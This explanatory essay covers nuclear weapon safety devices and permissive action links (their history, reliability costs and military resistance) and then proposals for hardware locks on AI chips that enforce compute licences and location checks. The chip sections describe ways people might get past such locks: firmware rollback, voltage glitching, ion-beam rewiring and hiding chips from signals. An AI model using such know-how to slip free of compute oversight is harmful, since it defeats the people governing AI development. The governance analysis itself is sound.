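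The concession also requires a difference between accidents and use that a device can detect. The heat needed to destroy a weak link must be well above any the weapon meets on its way to a target. Where accidents and use produce similar conditions, the designer has to find another difference. A bomb can fall in either case, so the designer relies on the signal from the crew.

That signal protects a bomb only if the crew sends it late enough. Stevens says the B61-5, the first weapon with the new safety hardware, went on alert in Europe aboard ageing F-4 fighters that lacked the equipment to send the signal in flight. The Air Force chose to bypass the switch when loading the bombs, so they stood on alert with one of their two main safety devices disabled. Stevens had argued for keeping the switch in use until the crew entered the code for the PAL, the weapon's coded lock.

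The disagreement was partly about when each kind of switch should close. In Stevens's account, a safety switch should close as late as possible, preferably after the weapon is irrevocably on its way, while a use-control switch should close as soon as proper authorization arrives, so that the force is ready. Sandia has therefore kept safety and use control in separate hardware and separate departments. The Department of Defense manual also says that use-control features must not make a weapon less safe.

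### Why a code lock cannot use the same escape

A thief or a disobedient officer may have an undamaged weapon, whose weak link has not melted in a fire. They can supply power, send a published signal and perhaps imitate a flight. An unauthorised attempt can therefore be physically identical to an authorised one, differing only in whether someone with the authority to release the code has done so.

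Unlike a safety device, which can be left shut forever after a disaster, a code lock has to open in the middle of a nuclear war. General Lyman Lemnitzer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned at a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that American weapons might become unusable if an enemy destroyed a headquarters.

Designers could not set a target like Walske's for use control either. Engineers can roughly estimate how often accidents happen, and they can test a switch against heat or shock. But Stevens recalls that when Sandia began its main programme on use control in 1963, it had no performance specification to design against, because nobody had defined the threats or the right responses to them. The laboratory instead appointed engineers to attack its own devices, which it called "blackhatting". An early coded switch made noise as it operated, and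 specialists at the National Security Agency tried for about two weeks to work out its code. They failed, but John Kane, a Sandia engineer, then found a way.

Later PALs can disable the weapon after too many wrong codes, much as a weak link disables it in a fire. A fire almost never happens during an authorised launch, but wrong codes easily could, because a tired crew may make mistakes or the message may arrive garbled. The PAL could then disable a weapon that the authority still wants to work.

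Suppose a crew mistypes a code once in 20 attempts, and the lock allows three tries. If the mistakes are independent, all three tries will fail once in 8,000 times, which may be acceptable. But if the crew received the wrong code, all three will fail no matter how carefully it types. Allowing more tries doesn't help that crew, and it gives a thief more guesses.

### How PALs came about

The coded switch began as a safety device. Demolition charges don't fly, so a sensor couldn't detect their flight. Don Wilkes, an engineer at Sandia, invented a switch that responded to a series of electrical pulses instead. In 1960 Sandia staff showed the work to Harold Agnew of Los Alamos. That December Agnew toured NATO bases in Europe with members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and realized that the switch might solve a different problem.

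US law required American custody of the nuclear weapons that allied forces would use in a war. The committee found that some of this was what its chairman, Chet Holifield, later called "token custody". An ally's government might be unstable, or a group of its officers might seize the weapons. If a weapon had a coded switch inside, anyone holding it would also need the code to use it.

President Kennedy made the idea policy on 6 June 1962. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. Holifield's committee had wanted a narrower programme, and thought locks unnecessary on weapons entirely under American control, such as those on US ships.

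The memorandum came with an analysis by Jerome Wiesner, the President's science adviser, which listed four possible purposes for a lock, from easiest to hardest. The first two were to stop a single deranged person and to satisfy the legal and political need for American control. The third was to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle, and the fourth was to keep a weapon useless after an organised group or a foreign power had seized it. Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops from unauthorised use. To fully meet the fourth purpose, he thought it would need further development, such as a mechanism that would destroy the weapon if someone tried to bypass the lock.

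Accounts differ over whether the first locks were mechanical or electrical. Wiesner's plan included both. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get electromechanical locks that needed a numerical code. Some bombs could not easily take this equipment, so in the interim they would have a mechanical combination lock over the arming-plug socket. Troops would keep the plugs for those bombs and for several short-range weapons in safes that could destroy their contents.

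The documents contradict another claim in some accounts, that the work was complete by September 1962. That month Congress was still considering a request for about $23 million to develop and make the devices, and Wiesner estimated that installation would finish in August 1964. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) was still meant to speed up the work. Other forces waited longer. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for Minuteman, the main US land-based missile, until a feasibility report was ready. By Bellovin's account, some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974, half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981, and missile submarines had a use-control system by 1997.

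### Codes and categories

The published categories of PAL run from A to F, with no E. The earliest mechanical locks had no letter.

| Category | Length of code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical locks | 3 numbers, later 5 | Two people could each hold part of the longer combination |
| A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles; a portable device enters the code |
| B | 4 digits | Newer version of A, with remote entry by wire for weapons on aircraft |
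| C | 6 digits | Locks out the user after a limited number of wrong codes |
| D | 6 digits | Accepts several kinds of code, including codes for training and for disabling the weapon |
| F | 12 digits | Disables the weapon after repeated wrong codes |

A longer code makes guessing less likely to succeed, but only if the lock also limits the number of guesses. Someone who can try as often as they like will eventually find any four-digit code, since there are only 10,000. With ten guesses, the chance of success is one in 1,000 for four digits, one in 100,000 for six and one in 100 billion for twelve. Twelve digits are easier to mistype than four, but the longer code reduces reliability only slightly if the crew has a correct code and enters it carefully.

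An attacker can try to bypass a lock instead of guessing its code, so designers also have to make it hard to bypass. Bellovin reports that people could bypass the early devices, though with difficulty, and that the newest type appears to resist this. He infers that a PAL interrupts some path that every detonation must use, and that protective casing keeps an attacker from reaching the circuits beyond it. How the devices actually do this is secret. Bellovin has never held a security clearance, and he presents his designs as hypotheses.

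The codes let commanders do more than lock or unlock a weapon. One code can arm a particular group of weapons while leaving others locked. Others test the device, disarm the weapon or replace an old code with a new one. Replacing codes is important because someone may copy or leak them, but if technicians change the code in a bomb and the command centre keeps the old one, an authorised user will be unable to unlock the bomb.

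The United States introduced a code management system to simplify this work. Development began in 1995, and the system became fully operational in November 2001. Staff use its nine software products and five pieces of hardware to change codes and to lock and unlock weapons. By the spring of 2004, the system covered every PAL.

The President's card and the briefcase that aides keep nearby hold only authentication codes, not the PAL codes that unlock the weapons. Bellovin writes that air bases hold the PAL codes in encrypted form. In his reconstruction, a launch order could include the key to decrypt them. The weapons would then stay locked until the order arrived, and headquarters would not have to send a separate code for every bomb.

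Commanders can also make a PAL more or less strict without changing the device. Wiesner pointed out in 1962 that any level of command could hold the combination. If a distant headquarters kept it, using the weapon would depend on a message getting through. In an emergency, the government could release the combination to the American custodian in the field, who could then use the weapon as quickly as if it had no lock. The lock would still stop a thief or an ally who lacked the combination, but no longer the custodian.

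## What did locks and safety devices cost in readiness?

The safeguard known to have disabled the most American nuclear weapons was a safety device, not a coded lock. It was inside the W47, the warhead of the Polaris missile. The first US ballistic-missile submarine went on patrol with Polaris in November 1960, and it later emerged that many of the fleet's warheads would probably have failed to explode.

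### The Polaris warhead

In 1958 the Livermore laboratory, which designed the W47 warhead, tested what would happen if the warhead's conventional explosive went off at a single point. The test produced a nuclear explosion equal to about 100 tons of TNT. The limit for such accidents is now four pounds of TNT, about 50,000 times less.

Livermore needed more nuclear tests to correct the design, but that autumn the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing until 1961. Livermore therefore kept the core as it was and added what Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, call a mechanical safing device. Later histories describe it as a wire containing boron and cadmium, which absorb neutrons, the particles that carry a chain reaction from one atom to the next. Workers folded the wire into the hollow core when they built the warhead.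 An accidental explosion could still crush the core, but the wire would absorb too many neutrons for the reaction to grow. When the warhead armed, a small motor pulled the wire out.

Every authorised detonation now depended on the motor removing the whole wire. The wire could become brittle in storage and might then snap or jam partway. Miller and colleagues report that corrosion prevented the mechanism from fully arming in a large number of warheads sampled from the stockpile.

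The usual estimate is that between half and three quarters of the warheads would have been duds. The Livermore report is consistent with this estimate but does not confirm it, because it gives no percentage. It refers only to "a large fraction" of the warheads and adds that the number of duds was rising with age.

A Polaris submarine carried 16 missiles, so on that estimate only four to eight of its warheads would have worked. Suppose duds were scattered at random. A planner who wanted a 95% chance of at least one explosion on a target would need two missiles if nine in ten warheads worked, five if half worked, and eleven if only a quarter worked.

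Engineers found no practical way to repair the mechanism, so they replaced the warhead's fission trigger with one already known to be safe against a detonation at a single point. A nuclear test confirmed that the new combination worked. The replacement needed no wire, so it met the safety requirement without adding anything that could block an authorised detonation.

The halt in testing therefore contributed as much to the W47 failure as the demand for safety did. While Livermore could not test a new trigger, it could make the warhead safer only by adding a part that had to work every time. Once it could test again, it improved the trigger itself. In *No Serious Problems* (Mello 1995), a review written for a citizens' group, the Livermore physicist Ray Kidder blames nine stockpile problems of the 1960s on the rush to build and field weapons during the moratorium. Miller and colleagues were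 arguing for more nuclear tests and Mello was arguing against expensive new laboratories, but both accounts attribute problems of that period to insufficient testing.

### Other costs of safety

A second warhead, the W52 for the Army's Sergeant missile, lost most of its power because of a safety improvement. In 1959 two accidents at Los Alamos killed six people and showed that the type of explosive in the W52's trigger was too easy to set off. The laboratory changed to a less sensitive explosive, which also released somewhat less energy. Because of the moratorium, it could check the new design only with calculations and non-nuclear experiments.

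The W52 entered the stockpile in April 1962. When Los Alamos later tested it, Miller and colleagues write, the explosion had only a fraction of the expected force, too little to be militarily acceptable. A corrected design passed a nuclear test within three months. The safeguard was a change of material, with no moving part to jam, but it still made the weapon fail the "always" requirement in a way the designers had not foreseen.

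By 1967 the laboratories were openly discussing how safety devices reduced reliability. Stevens reprints a memo from that March by W. J. Howard of Sandia, who warned that designers had put so many safety components in series that adding more might do harm. Howard described an audience "pained" by recent evidence of how much mechanical safing had reduced reliability.

The memo suggested asking exactly when a weapon needed protection. A warhead for a missile in a silo might need an extra device while it was travelling but not once it was installed. Designers could then put the device in the shipping container, so that it added no weight or risk of failure to the missile. Howard also saw that a lock could make a weapon less safe, because lightning might send power into the warhead through the PAL's wires.

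### Military objections to coded locks

The armed forces had resisted coded locks from the start. In 1961 three high-level committees studied whether American weapons in NATO countries needed new control devices. Some of the committees recommended no hardware because they thought ordinary security measures were enough. According to Stevens, the services also insisted on changing the designers' name for the lock, "prescribed action link", to "permissive action link" during an argument over how much civilians should control.

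One objection to the first missile locks was that they made the weapons harder to use. The locks had to be opened on the ground before a crew could commit the missile to its target, which added a step when delay mattered most. They also needed portable controllers and battery packs, and the batteries and chargers began to fail. Sandia sent two engineers, Ken Flynn and Gene Ives, to help the troops with the equipment and report faults so the laboratory could change the design. Some officers thought civilians had forced the locks on them and that the faults endangered their missions.

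These faults were real, and a dead battery could have left a crew unable to unlock a missile it had orders to fire. But Stevens gives no failure rate, so nobody can tell from this account how many missiles the locks would have kept from launching. Having engineers on site eased some of the resentment, though Stevens says some officers were still resentful decades later.

The other objection was that the locks implied an insult to the people handling the weapons. Sandia had heard this before, when its staff called the motion sensors for warheads "goofproofers" and the Air Force bluntly told a Sandia manager that it had no "goof-off" personnel. A coded lock could cause more offence because it guarded against disobedience as well as clumsiness.

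### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

The best-known story about resistance to locks concerns the Minuteman missile. Its crews worked in underground launch centres, where an eight-digit code on a panel was supposed to keep the missiles locked until a valid order arrived.

Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later a scholar of nuclear command. In 2004 he wrote that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had quietly set the code for their locks to eight zeros. By his account, the command worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock interfering with a wartime order. Crews even had to check, as part of the launch checklist, that nobody had dialled in any digit other than zero. Robert McNamara, who had promoted the locks as Secretary of Defense, told Blair that the news was shocking. According to Blair, real codes replaced the zeros in 1977.

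An eight-digit code has 100 million possible values. If every crew knows the code, a missing code will almost never stop an authorised launch, but the lock will no longer stop a crew from launching without authorisation. On Blair's account, Strategic Air Command had in effect removed the lock without changing the hardware.

In 2014 the Air Force denied the story, telling Congress that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable or launch a Minuteman missile. Read literally, this doesn't deny everything Blair had said. It doesn't cover which digits were set on the panels before 1977, or whether crews then needed a secret code from someone else. If the zeros meant that the lock was switched off, a crew would have had no code to "use", and both Blair and the Air Force could be right. The Air Force may still have meant to reject his whole account.

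Blair's evidence is strongest on the panel and checklist he saw himself at his own base while he served there. It is less direct on why the command chose zeros, or what crews did elsewhere in the 1960s. The Air Force gave no alternative history of the codes that would settle these points.

Steven Bellovin, the computer scientist who reconstructed how PALs work, accepts that real codes came late but thinks the need for readiness explains only part of the delay. In *When your security is too secure* (2025), he attributes much of the resistance to use control to politics. Senior generals thought President Kennedy too young, too inexperienced and too liberal, and they took the order to fit locks to mean that he distrusted the military. Bellovin thinks they misread it, because the original order arose from worries about host countries and about Soviet-bloc troops overrunning bases abroad.

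Minuteman was different because its missiles were based on American soil. Its coded switch was a check on the launch crews, while senior officers had access to the codes. The older safeguard required two people to turn two keys, several metres apart, within a few seconds of each other. From what Bellovin has read, the launch officers all worked out how one person could turn both keys, by fastening a spoon to one and pulling it with a string.

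That trick would not have been enough for an immediate launch, because a second launch centre normally also had to send a command. A command from one centre alone started a delay, during which the other centres could cancel it. But without a secret code, the remaining protection depended on other crews being alert and honest.

Distrust of Kennedy can't fully explain why the codes stayed at all zeros until 1977, fourteen years after his death. Fear of a blocked launch fits the later years better, though no crew had ever received a valid wartime order and found that its code didn't work.

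### Why American submarines went longest without codes

According to Stevens, the Navy long controlled nuclear weapons on ships by insisting that each have a removable part, which the local commander would keep until it was time to use the weapon. Putting the part back took time, and for submarine missiles the loss of readiness became "intolerable".

A lock that needed a code from shore was even harder to accept. Missile submarines were meant to strike back after everything else had been destroyed, and such a lock would have made them depend on the communication link most likely to fail. Seawater blocks most radio signals, so a submerged submarine has to trail an antenna or come near the surface to receive messages. Very low frequencies reach a little way into the water, but they carry information slowly and need huge transmitters, which an enemy could destroy early in a war. The United States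 kept aircraft in the air as backup transmitters.

The threat was also smaller than at a base in Europe, because no foreign soldier or thief could easily reach a warhead under the ocean. The people who might misuse one were the crew, and the Navy relied on the fact that they could launch only by acting together. Two officers had to check that a launch message was genuine. The captain and the weapons officer each controlled part of the launch equipment, and other sailors had to prepare the missiles and hold the submarine at the right depth.

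If four people each had a one-in-1,000 chance of going along with an unlawful launch and decided independently, the chance that all four would do so would be one in a trillion. But a captain who showed the others a convincing forged message could deceive them all at once. Adding more obedient sailors does little to prevent this kind of failure, known as a common-cause failure.

Requiring many people to take part in a launch also fails as a safeguard if one person can bypass the others. According to Stevens, a safety review of the later Polaris A-3 missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could launch a missile by tampering with the metal shields around the launch circuits. The Navy proposed changes, but Richard Shay of the Atomic Energy Commission judged them inadequate. The Navy eventually had to alter equipment and procedures across the fleet, which cost millions of dollars.

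After the Cold War, a government review led by the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick recommended stronger controls, and by 1997 American missile submarines had them. A key needed for launch is now locked in a safe on board, and the crew doesn't know the combination until the launch order supplies it.

This arrangement reduces readiness only slightly as long as crews may fire only when ordered to. The order has to reach the submarine anyway, so including the safe's combination in it adds only a small chance of error. The loss of readiness is much greater if no order can arrive, because a crew meant to retaliate on its own could not open the safe. That risk became easier to accept once a surprise attack on Washington seemed less likely.

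### What Britain chose

Britain planned for that case. It has kept at least one missile submarine on patrol since 1969. During the Cold War, a few Soviet missiles could have destroyed London within minutes of the first warning, killing the Prime Minister and anyone named as a deputy. If the submarines had needed a code held only in London, the same attack might have left all of them unable to fire.

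Each Prime Minister therefore writes a letter to the commander of every missile submarine, with instructions for what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letter stays sealed in a safe on board, and officials destroy it unopened when the Prime Minister leaves office. Its contents are secret, but the options are said to include retaliating, holding fire, leaving the choice to the commander and placing the submarine under an ally's command. A commander could carry out an instruction to retaliate only if the submarine already had everything needed to launch, and British Trident submarines do, as Narang reported.

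Pride was also one reason for resisting locks. In the 1960s Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser on defence, urged Britain to adopt PALs. The Royal Navy replied that it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might defy their orders. Even the Royal Air Force, which kept its bombs at bases on land, did without codes. Until it withdrew its last nuclear bombs in 1998, crews armed them with a key like one for a bicycle lock.

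The British arrangement still meets the "always" requirement if London is destroyed, but it leaves training and procedure as the main barriers to misuse. No crew has tried to launch without orders, so it is unclear how well these barriers would work against a determined captain who gave the crew a plausible story.

### Orders given in advance

President Eisenhower's advance authorisation dealt with the same problem by giving more people the power to decide. Instructions drawn up in 1959 allowed commanders to use nuclear weapons to defend the United States and its forces against certain attacks, and to retaliate for a nuclear attack on the country if they could not reach the President. This authority was most necessary in air defence. Fighters carried nuclear rockets to shoot down bombers, and by the time a pilot saw the target, there might be only minutes left to ask for permission.

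Eisenhower worried about giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons even as he approved it, and he was reluctant to put it in writing. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned Kennedy that a subordinate commander facing a large Russian military action could start a nuclear war if a communications failure at either end kept him from reaching the President.

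Delegation works like adding switches in parallel, because any one commander with authority can give the order. Suppose, with invented figures, that a surprise attack has a 30% chance of preventing any order from the President. Seven commanders hold authority in advance, and each has a 50% chance of surviving with working communications. If their fates are independent, the chance that none of them can act is one in 128. The chance that no order gets out then falls from 30% to about 0.2%.

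Each commander is also another person who could wrongly order a strike. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so in a year, the chance that at least one of the seven will is about 0.07% a year, or about 2% over 30 years. The gain in "always" may also be smaller than calculated, because an enemy would aim at all seven headquarters at once.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", to retaliate even if the country's leaders were dead. It went on duty in 1985. In a test in November 1984, a special missile broadcast a launch order as it flew, and an intercontinental missile at another site launched in response.

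Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command systems, described how Perimeter was meant to operate. In a crisis, the leadership could switch it on. A small crew in a deep bunker would then monitor whether they had lost contact with the top command and whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The sensors looked for signs such as light, radiation, ground shaking and sudden changes in pressure. If both had happened, the crew would fire command missiles, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces in case ordinary communications were gone.

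Soviet designers considered making Perimeter fully automatic, but in Yarynich's account the leadership rejected that version and kept people in the bunker. Popular accounts often describe Perimeter as a machine that would start a nuclear war by itself. Russia has confirmed that the system still exists, but its present condition and rules are secret.

Perimeter's three conditions must all be met, which makes a false release less likely. But Perimeter can send a launch order when the General Staff can't, so it adds another way for an order to go out wrongly. If an accidental nuclear explosion in a crisis coincided with a communications failure, it could trigger the sensors and meet the loss-of-contact condition even though no enemy had attacked. The officers would then have to decide whether to launch with little information and nobody to ask.

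Yarynich thought Perimeter could also make a mistaken war less likely. Without it, Soviet leaders who saw missiles on a radar screen would have had a few minutes to choose between firing at once and risking losing the ability to respond. With Perimeter switched on, they could wait to see whether the warning was real, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died.

Whether this outweighs the added risk depends on whether a launch on a false warning is more likely than a false activation of Perimeter. Soviet warning systems raised false alarms, most famously in September 1983, whereas there is no public record of Perimeter coming close to activation. This record favours Yarynich's argument, but it would probably look much the same if the leadership had rarely or never switched Perimeter on.

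The Soviet government also kept the system secret during the Cold War, so the system could not deter an American attack. Its value at the time was that it reassured the few Soviet leaders who knew about it.

### Did locks make the force less reliable?

Samples from the stockpile showed that the W47 would often not arm, and a nuclear test showed that the W52 was too weak. Both failures resulted from attempts to prevent accidents, and neither involved a coded lock (PAL). The public evidence that PALs reduced readiness is much thinner. It consists of battery and charger faults with no published rate, and warnings that codes might not arrive.

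Figures for the whole stockpile suggest that serious defects of any kind were uncommon. Mello describes a 1994 Sandia study of about 300 problems found over thirty years. Half had no effect on reliability, and at least another 40% would have affected it only slightly. Fewer than one in ten would have lowered the chance of a full-strength explosion by ten percentage points or more.

A count like this is a poor measure of the damage done by the worst cases. The W47's safing device counts as one problem out of 300, but it affected many of the warheads on the submarines that were supposed to survive a first strike. The study also covered only weapons, so its count could include a faulty switch but not what the military feared most, which was that a headquarters would be destroyed before it sent the code.

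The generals' fear that unlock codes might not arrive during a nuclear war is harder to dismiss than the complaints about hardware. No test or exercise can show how many codes would arrive after hundreds of nuclear explosions, so the lack of measured failures doesn't prove the generals wrong.

Weak safeguards could reduce readiness too. In the late 1950s, new concerns arose about whether the B28 bomb could produce a nuclear explosion in an accident. Miller and colleagues write that, as a result, some bomber missions in Europe were put on hold at a time of high international tension, and the B28 was in effect grounded. After the Goldsboro crash, Stevens reports, bombs of the type involved were taken off duty and stored until the Air Force had fitted the delayed safety modification. In 1990 Defense Secretary Richard Cheney permanently stopped the Air Force from loading one type of nuclear missile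 on alert bombers in peacetime, because of doubts about the missile's safety.

A bomb in storage can't be used for a strike at short notice. In each of these cases, a better safety device fitted earlier might have kept more weapons ready, even if the device occasionally failed.

Supporters of PALs made a similar argument about locks. A government that fears theft or misuse will want to keep its weapons at a few well-guarded depots, where an enemy can destroy many of them at once. If the weapons are locked, the government can spread them among more bases, and earlier in a crisis. Locks may therefore leave more weapons usable after an attack.

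Suppose 20% of weapons in central depots would survive a surprise attack, compared with 70% of weapons spread among many bases. These figures are invented, but they show how high the false-block rate could be before the argument fails.

| Arrangement | Survive the attack | Lock opens when ordered | Usable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central depots, no lock | 20% | No lock | 20% |
| Many bases, no lock | 70% | No lock | 70% |
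| Many bases, lock fails 1% of the time | 70% | 99% | 69% |
| Many bases, 30% chance that the codes never arrive | 70% | 70% | 49% |

The locked weapons are more ready than unlocked weapons in depots unless the lock blocks more than 71% of authorised uses, and no measured fault in a permissive action link (PAL) comes close to that rate.

The last row combines two different kinds of failure. If a switch is faulty, the losses are scattered and most weapons still work. If all the bases wait for codes from one headquarters, there is a 30% chance that none of the weapons will work. The average is still 49%, but relying on one headquarters gives an enemy a reason to attempt a decapitation strike. Giving the codes to several headquarters reduces this danger but increases the number of people who could release them wrongly.

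The argument also assumes that weapons without locks would have stayed in depots, but by 1960 the United States had already placed unlocked nuclear bombs on allied aircraft in Europe that stood ready to take off. For those bombs, the fair comparison is with the second row of the table, and by that comparison a lock could only reduce the number that were usable. Locks would have helped readiness only if worries in Congress about custody would otherwise have forced the bombs back into central storage, where far fewer might have survived an attack.

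## How would a lock on an AI chip work, and what exists today?

Designers of chip locks propose licences that run out. Each licence is a cryptographically signed message that allows a chip a fixed amount of computation. The chip stops when it has used that amount unless a new licence has arrived. A nuclear weapon's lock has to open for use only once, because the weapon works only once, but an AI chip runs for years. If the chip's lock opened once and stayed open, whoever held the chip could use it for the rest of its working life.

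### Licences checked by firmware

The least ambitious proposal is offline licensing, in which the chip can check a licence without a live connection to the body that issued it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an option for a future with riskier AI, or for chip owners whom governments trust less.

The lock could sit in the chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and manages its operation. The firmware would count how much computation the owner may still do, lowering the count as the chip worked. To raise it, the owner would get a signed licence from an authoriser, such as a regulator, and load it onto the chip. The firmware would check the signature before adding the licensed amount, and would accept no more work once the count reached zero. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*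 (2026) describes a similar design, in which a small processor on the chip holds a signed certificate that a regulator must renew periodically. If the certificate expires, the chip slows down or halts.

Counting computation instead of days avoids the need for a clock that the authoriser can trust. A chip in someone else's building may not have one, because the owner could set the clock back.

Nvidia's H100, which many developers have used to train AI models, can do roughly 10¹⁵ training operations a second. A licence for a week at full speed would allow about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. An owner who ran the chip half the time would need a new licence every two weeks.

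The size of the licence also limits what a thief can do. Someone who steals 10,000 H100s, each with a full week's licence, can do at most 6 × 10²⁴ operations before the chips stop. That is 6% of the 10²⁶ operations at which developers had to report a training run to the US government under a 2023 executive order, since revoked. With six-month licences, the thief could pass that threshold. Shorter licences make a theft less useful, but honest owners have to renew them more often, and any renewal can go wrong.

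Much of the necessary hardware already exists. The H100 has cryptographic keys fused into it at the factory and checks that its firmware has a valid signature before running it. It can also prove its identity to a remote computer, a process called attestation. Petrie proposed building a lock from parts like these before designing the embedded off-switch, because it would be the fastest kind to deploy.

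A firmware lock depends entirely on one check. An attacker might avoid it by reloading an older version of the firmware, written before the lock existed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the H100 appears to have some protection against this, but that it is probably too weak, so a secure lock could require new chips. Attackers can also briefly disturb a chip's voltage, timed to make the chip skip the check.

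### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's embedded off-switch, published in September 2025, replaces the single checkpoint with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread throughout the chip. Each block does a simple job that the chip needs, such as sending data left or right according to the first digit of its address, but only while the block has permission.

When the chip powers on, every security block has a usage allowance of zero, so the jobs the blocks control are switched off. Each block generates a long random number, called a nonce. The chip collects the nonces and sends them to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. To approve, the authoriser signs each nonce with a private key and returns the result as a licence.

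The block then checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer built into the circuit, and checks that the licence is for the nonce it generated. If both checks pass, the block adds a set amount to its allowance. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and when it reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls until another licence arrives.

The random number, or nonce, prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block received two licences a day, the authoriser would issue about 36 trillion licences in five years. The chance that a new 128-bit nonce matched any earlier one would then be about one in 10²⁵.

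The chip checks a licence's signature with a public key, which can't be used to produce signatures. An attacker who takes the chip apart and reads every circuit therefore still can't forge a licence.

Petrie estimates that the signature check needs about 9,000 logic gates, which make up most of the roughly 40,000 transistors in each block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors. The H100 has 80 billion, so the blocks would take up about 0.5% of the die, the piece of silicon that holds the chip's circuits.

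Petrie argues that an attacker would have to disable most of the off-switch's blocks without damaging the circuits around them, whereas someone attacking a computer system usually needs to succeed only once. Laboratories can edit a chip's wiring with a beam of ions, but most of their tools are too coarse for the newest chips. Petrie would also put the lock's transistors right next to the ones they control, so that a slip while editing the wiring would ruin the chip.

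The blocks act like switches in series, so one faulty block can spoil a permitted calculation.

Petrie would put several block designs on the same chip, so that a single flaw is less likely to make every block fail. One design replaces the random number with a counter, in case the random numbers are predictable. Another uses a different kind of cryptography, because future quantum computers may be able to forge the usual signatures.

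Another variant uses no cryptography. Each block would store 10,000 secret bits, and the authoriser would keep a copy. The nonce would specify 50 of these bits, which the licence would have to supply. With monthly licences and a few restarts, a block would need about 100 licences in five years, which would reveal at most half the bits. An attacker who had recorded every licence would then know about 25 of the 50 bits in a typical request and have to guess the rest. The unknown bits have about 34 million possible combinations, so Petrie estimates that trying one a second would take about a year.

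The lock is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and Petrie mainly has in mind a secret project with a billion dollars. Spread over 10,000 chips, that budget allows at most $100,000 per chip, so the lock would stop the project if unlocking each chip cost more. A single unlocked chip could hardly train anything important, unlike a single stolen bomb, which could cause a catastrophe. A chip lock can therefore tolerate an occasional unauthorised unlocking, provided that the attacker has not found a way to repeat it cheaply.

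Petrie also sets an "always" requirement. Nobody should be able to use the security blocks to stop legitimate owners from using their chips.

### Why the chip has to stop by default

An off-switch could instead let the chip run until the authoriser ordered it to stop. Honest owners would prefer this, because a broken connection would not stop their chips. But the order has to reach the chip, and a thief can block it by disconnecting the chip from the internet and keeping it in a shielded room. The authoriser may not know which country the chip is in.

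An "off" signal may not reach a hidden chip, so Petrie's design is a deadman's switch. The chip stops if an expected signal doesn't arrive, much as a train stops when the driver lets go of the handle.

Nuclear strategists would say that chips locked this way "fail safe". General Lemnitzer's worry about locked weapons after a headquarters is lost also applies to these chips. The lock responds the same way whether a thief hides the chip or a builder cuts a data cable, because no licence arrives in either case. How long the owner has to repair the cable depends on the licence period and the remaining allowance.

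### A processor that checks the work

Firmware licences and security blocks limit how much a chip computes, whatever the computation is for. The most ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), would also restrict what the chip computes. A guarantee processor would sit beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, monitor the workload, and block anything that broke the rules the parties had agreed on.

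The rules would be software, so the parties could change them without replacing any chips. They might begin with a limit on the size of training runs and later require developers to test a model before deploying it. Whoever can approve a change would therefore have a lot of power. The proposal would make the whole system open source, so rival countries could inspect it for hidden functions before relying on it.

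One chip handles only a small part of a large training run, so a rule about the whole run has to cover the connections between chips. In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor encrypts and authenticates the data from its chip, so a chip outside the scheme could not read what the others sent. O'Gara and colleagues describe how encrypted connections could limit the number of chips that work together.

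A limit like that could have a large effect. A hundred thousand H100s running at full speed would need about 12 days to do 10²⁶ operations, but a thousand would need more than three years. To enforce it, nobody would have to judge what the run was for. Rules that depend on a run's purpose are much harder to write, because the guarantee processor would have to infer it from the computation.

The enclosure is meant to keep people from reaching the wiring and connecting the AI chip directly to other equipment, which would bypass the guarantee processor. If sensors detect a break-in, the device erases its secret keys or permanently blows internal fuses. A false alarm could therefore destroy a chip whose owner had done nothing wrong.

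A strong flexHEG would make it much less important which country a chip is in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that governments could then enforce rules from a distance, trusting that nobody had tampered with the chips.

### Finding a chip by signal delay

Location checking is already in use. It works because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, or about 200 in optical fibre. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs the challenge with its own key and sends it back, and the landmark measures the delay. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay gives the maximum distance it can be from the landmark.

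Suppose an owner says that a chip is in Singapore, and a server there sends it a message. If the chip were in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away in southern China, the message and reply would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light, and at least 26 through a perfectly straight fibre. If the reply comes within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen.

A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply may be in China, or it may be across the street on a congested network. An owner can make a chip appear farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make it appear closer. A fast reply can therefore be used to clear an honest owner, but a slow one doesn't prove smuggling.

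Each landmark puts the chip somewhere inside a circle, so several landmarks together narrow down where it could be. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies this method to rented AI chips. It tests each claimed location against all the circles and calculates how many kilometres the location falls outside them. The measurements are public, so an outsider can repeat the calculation.

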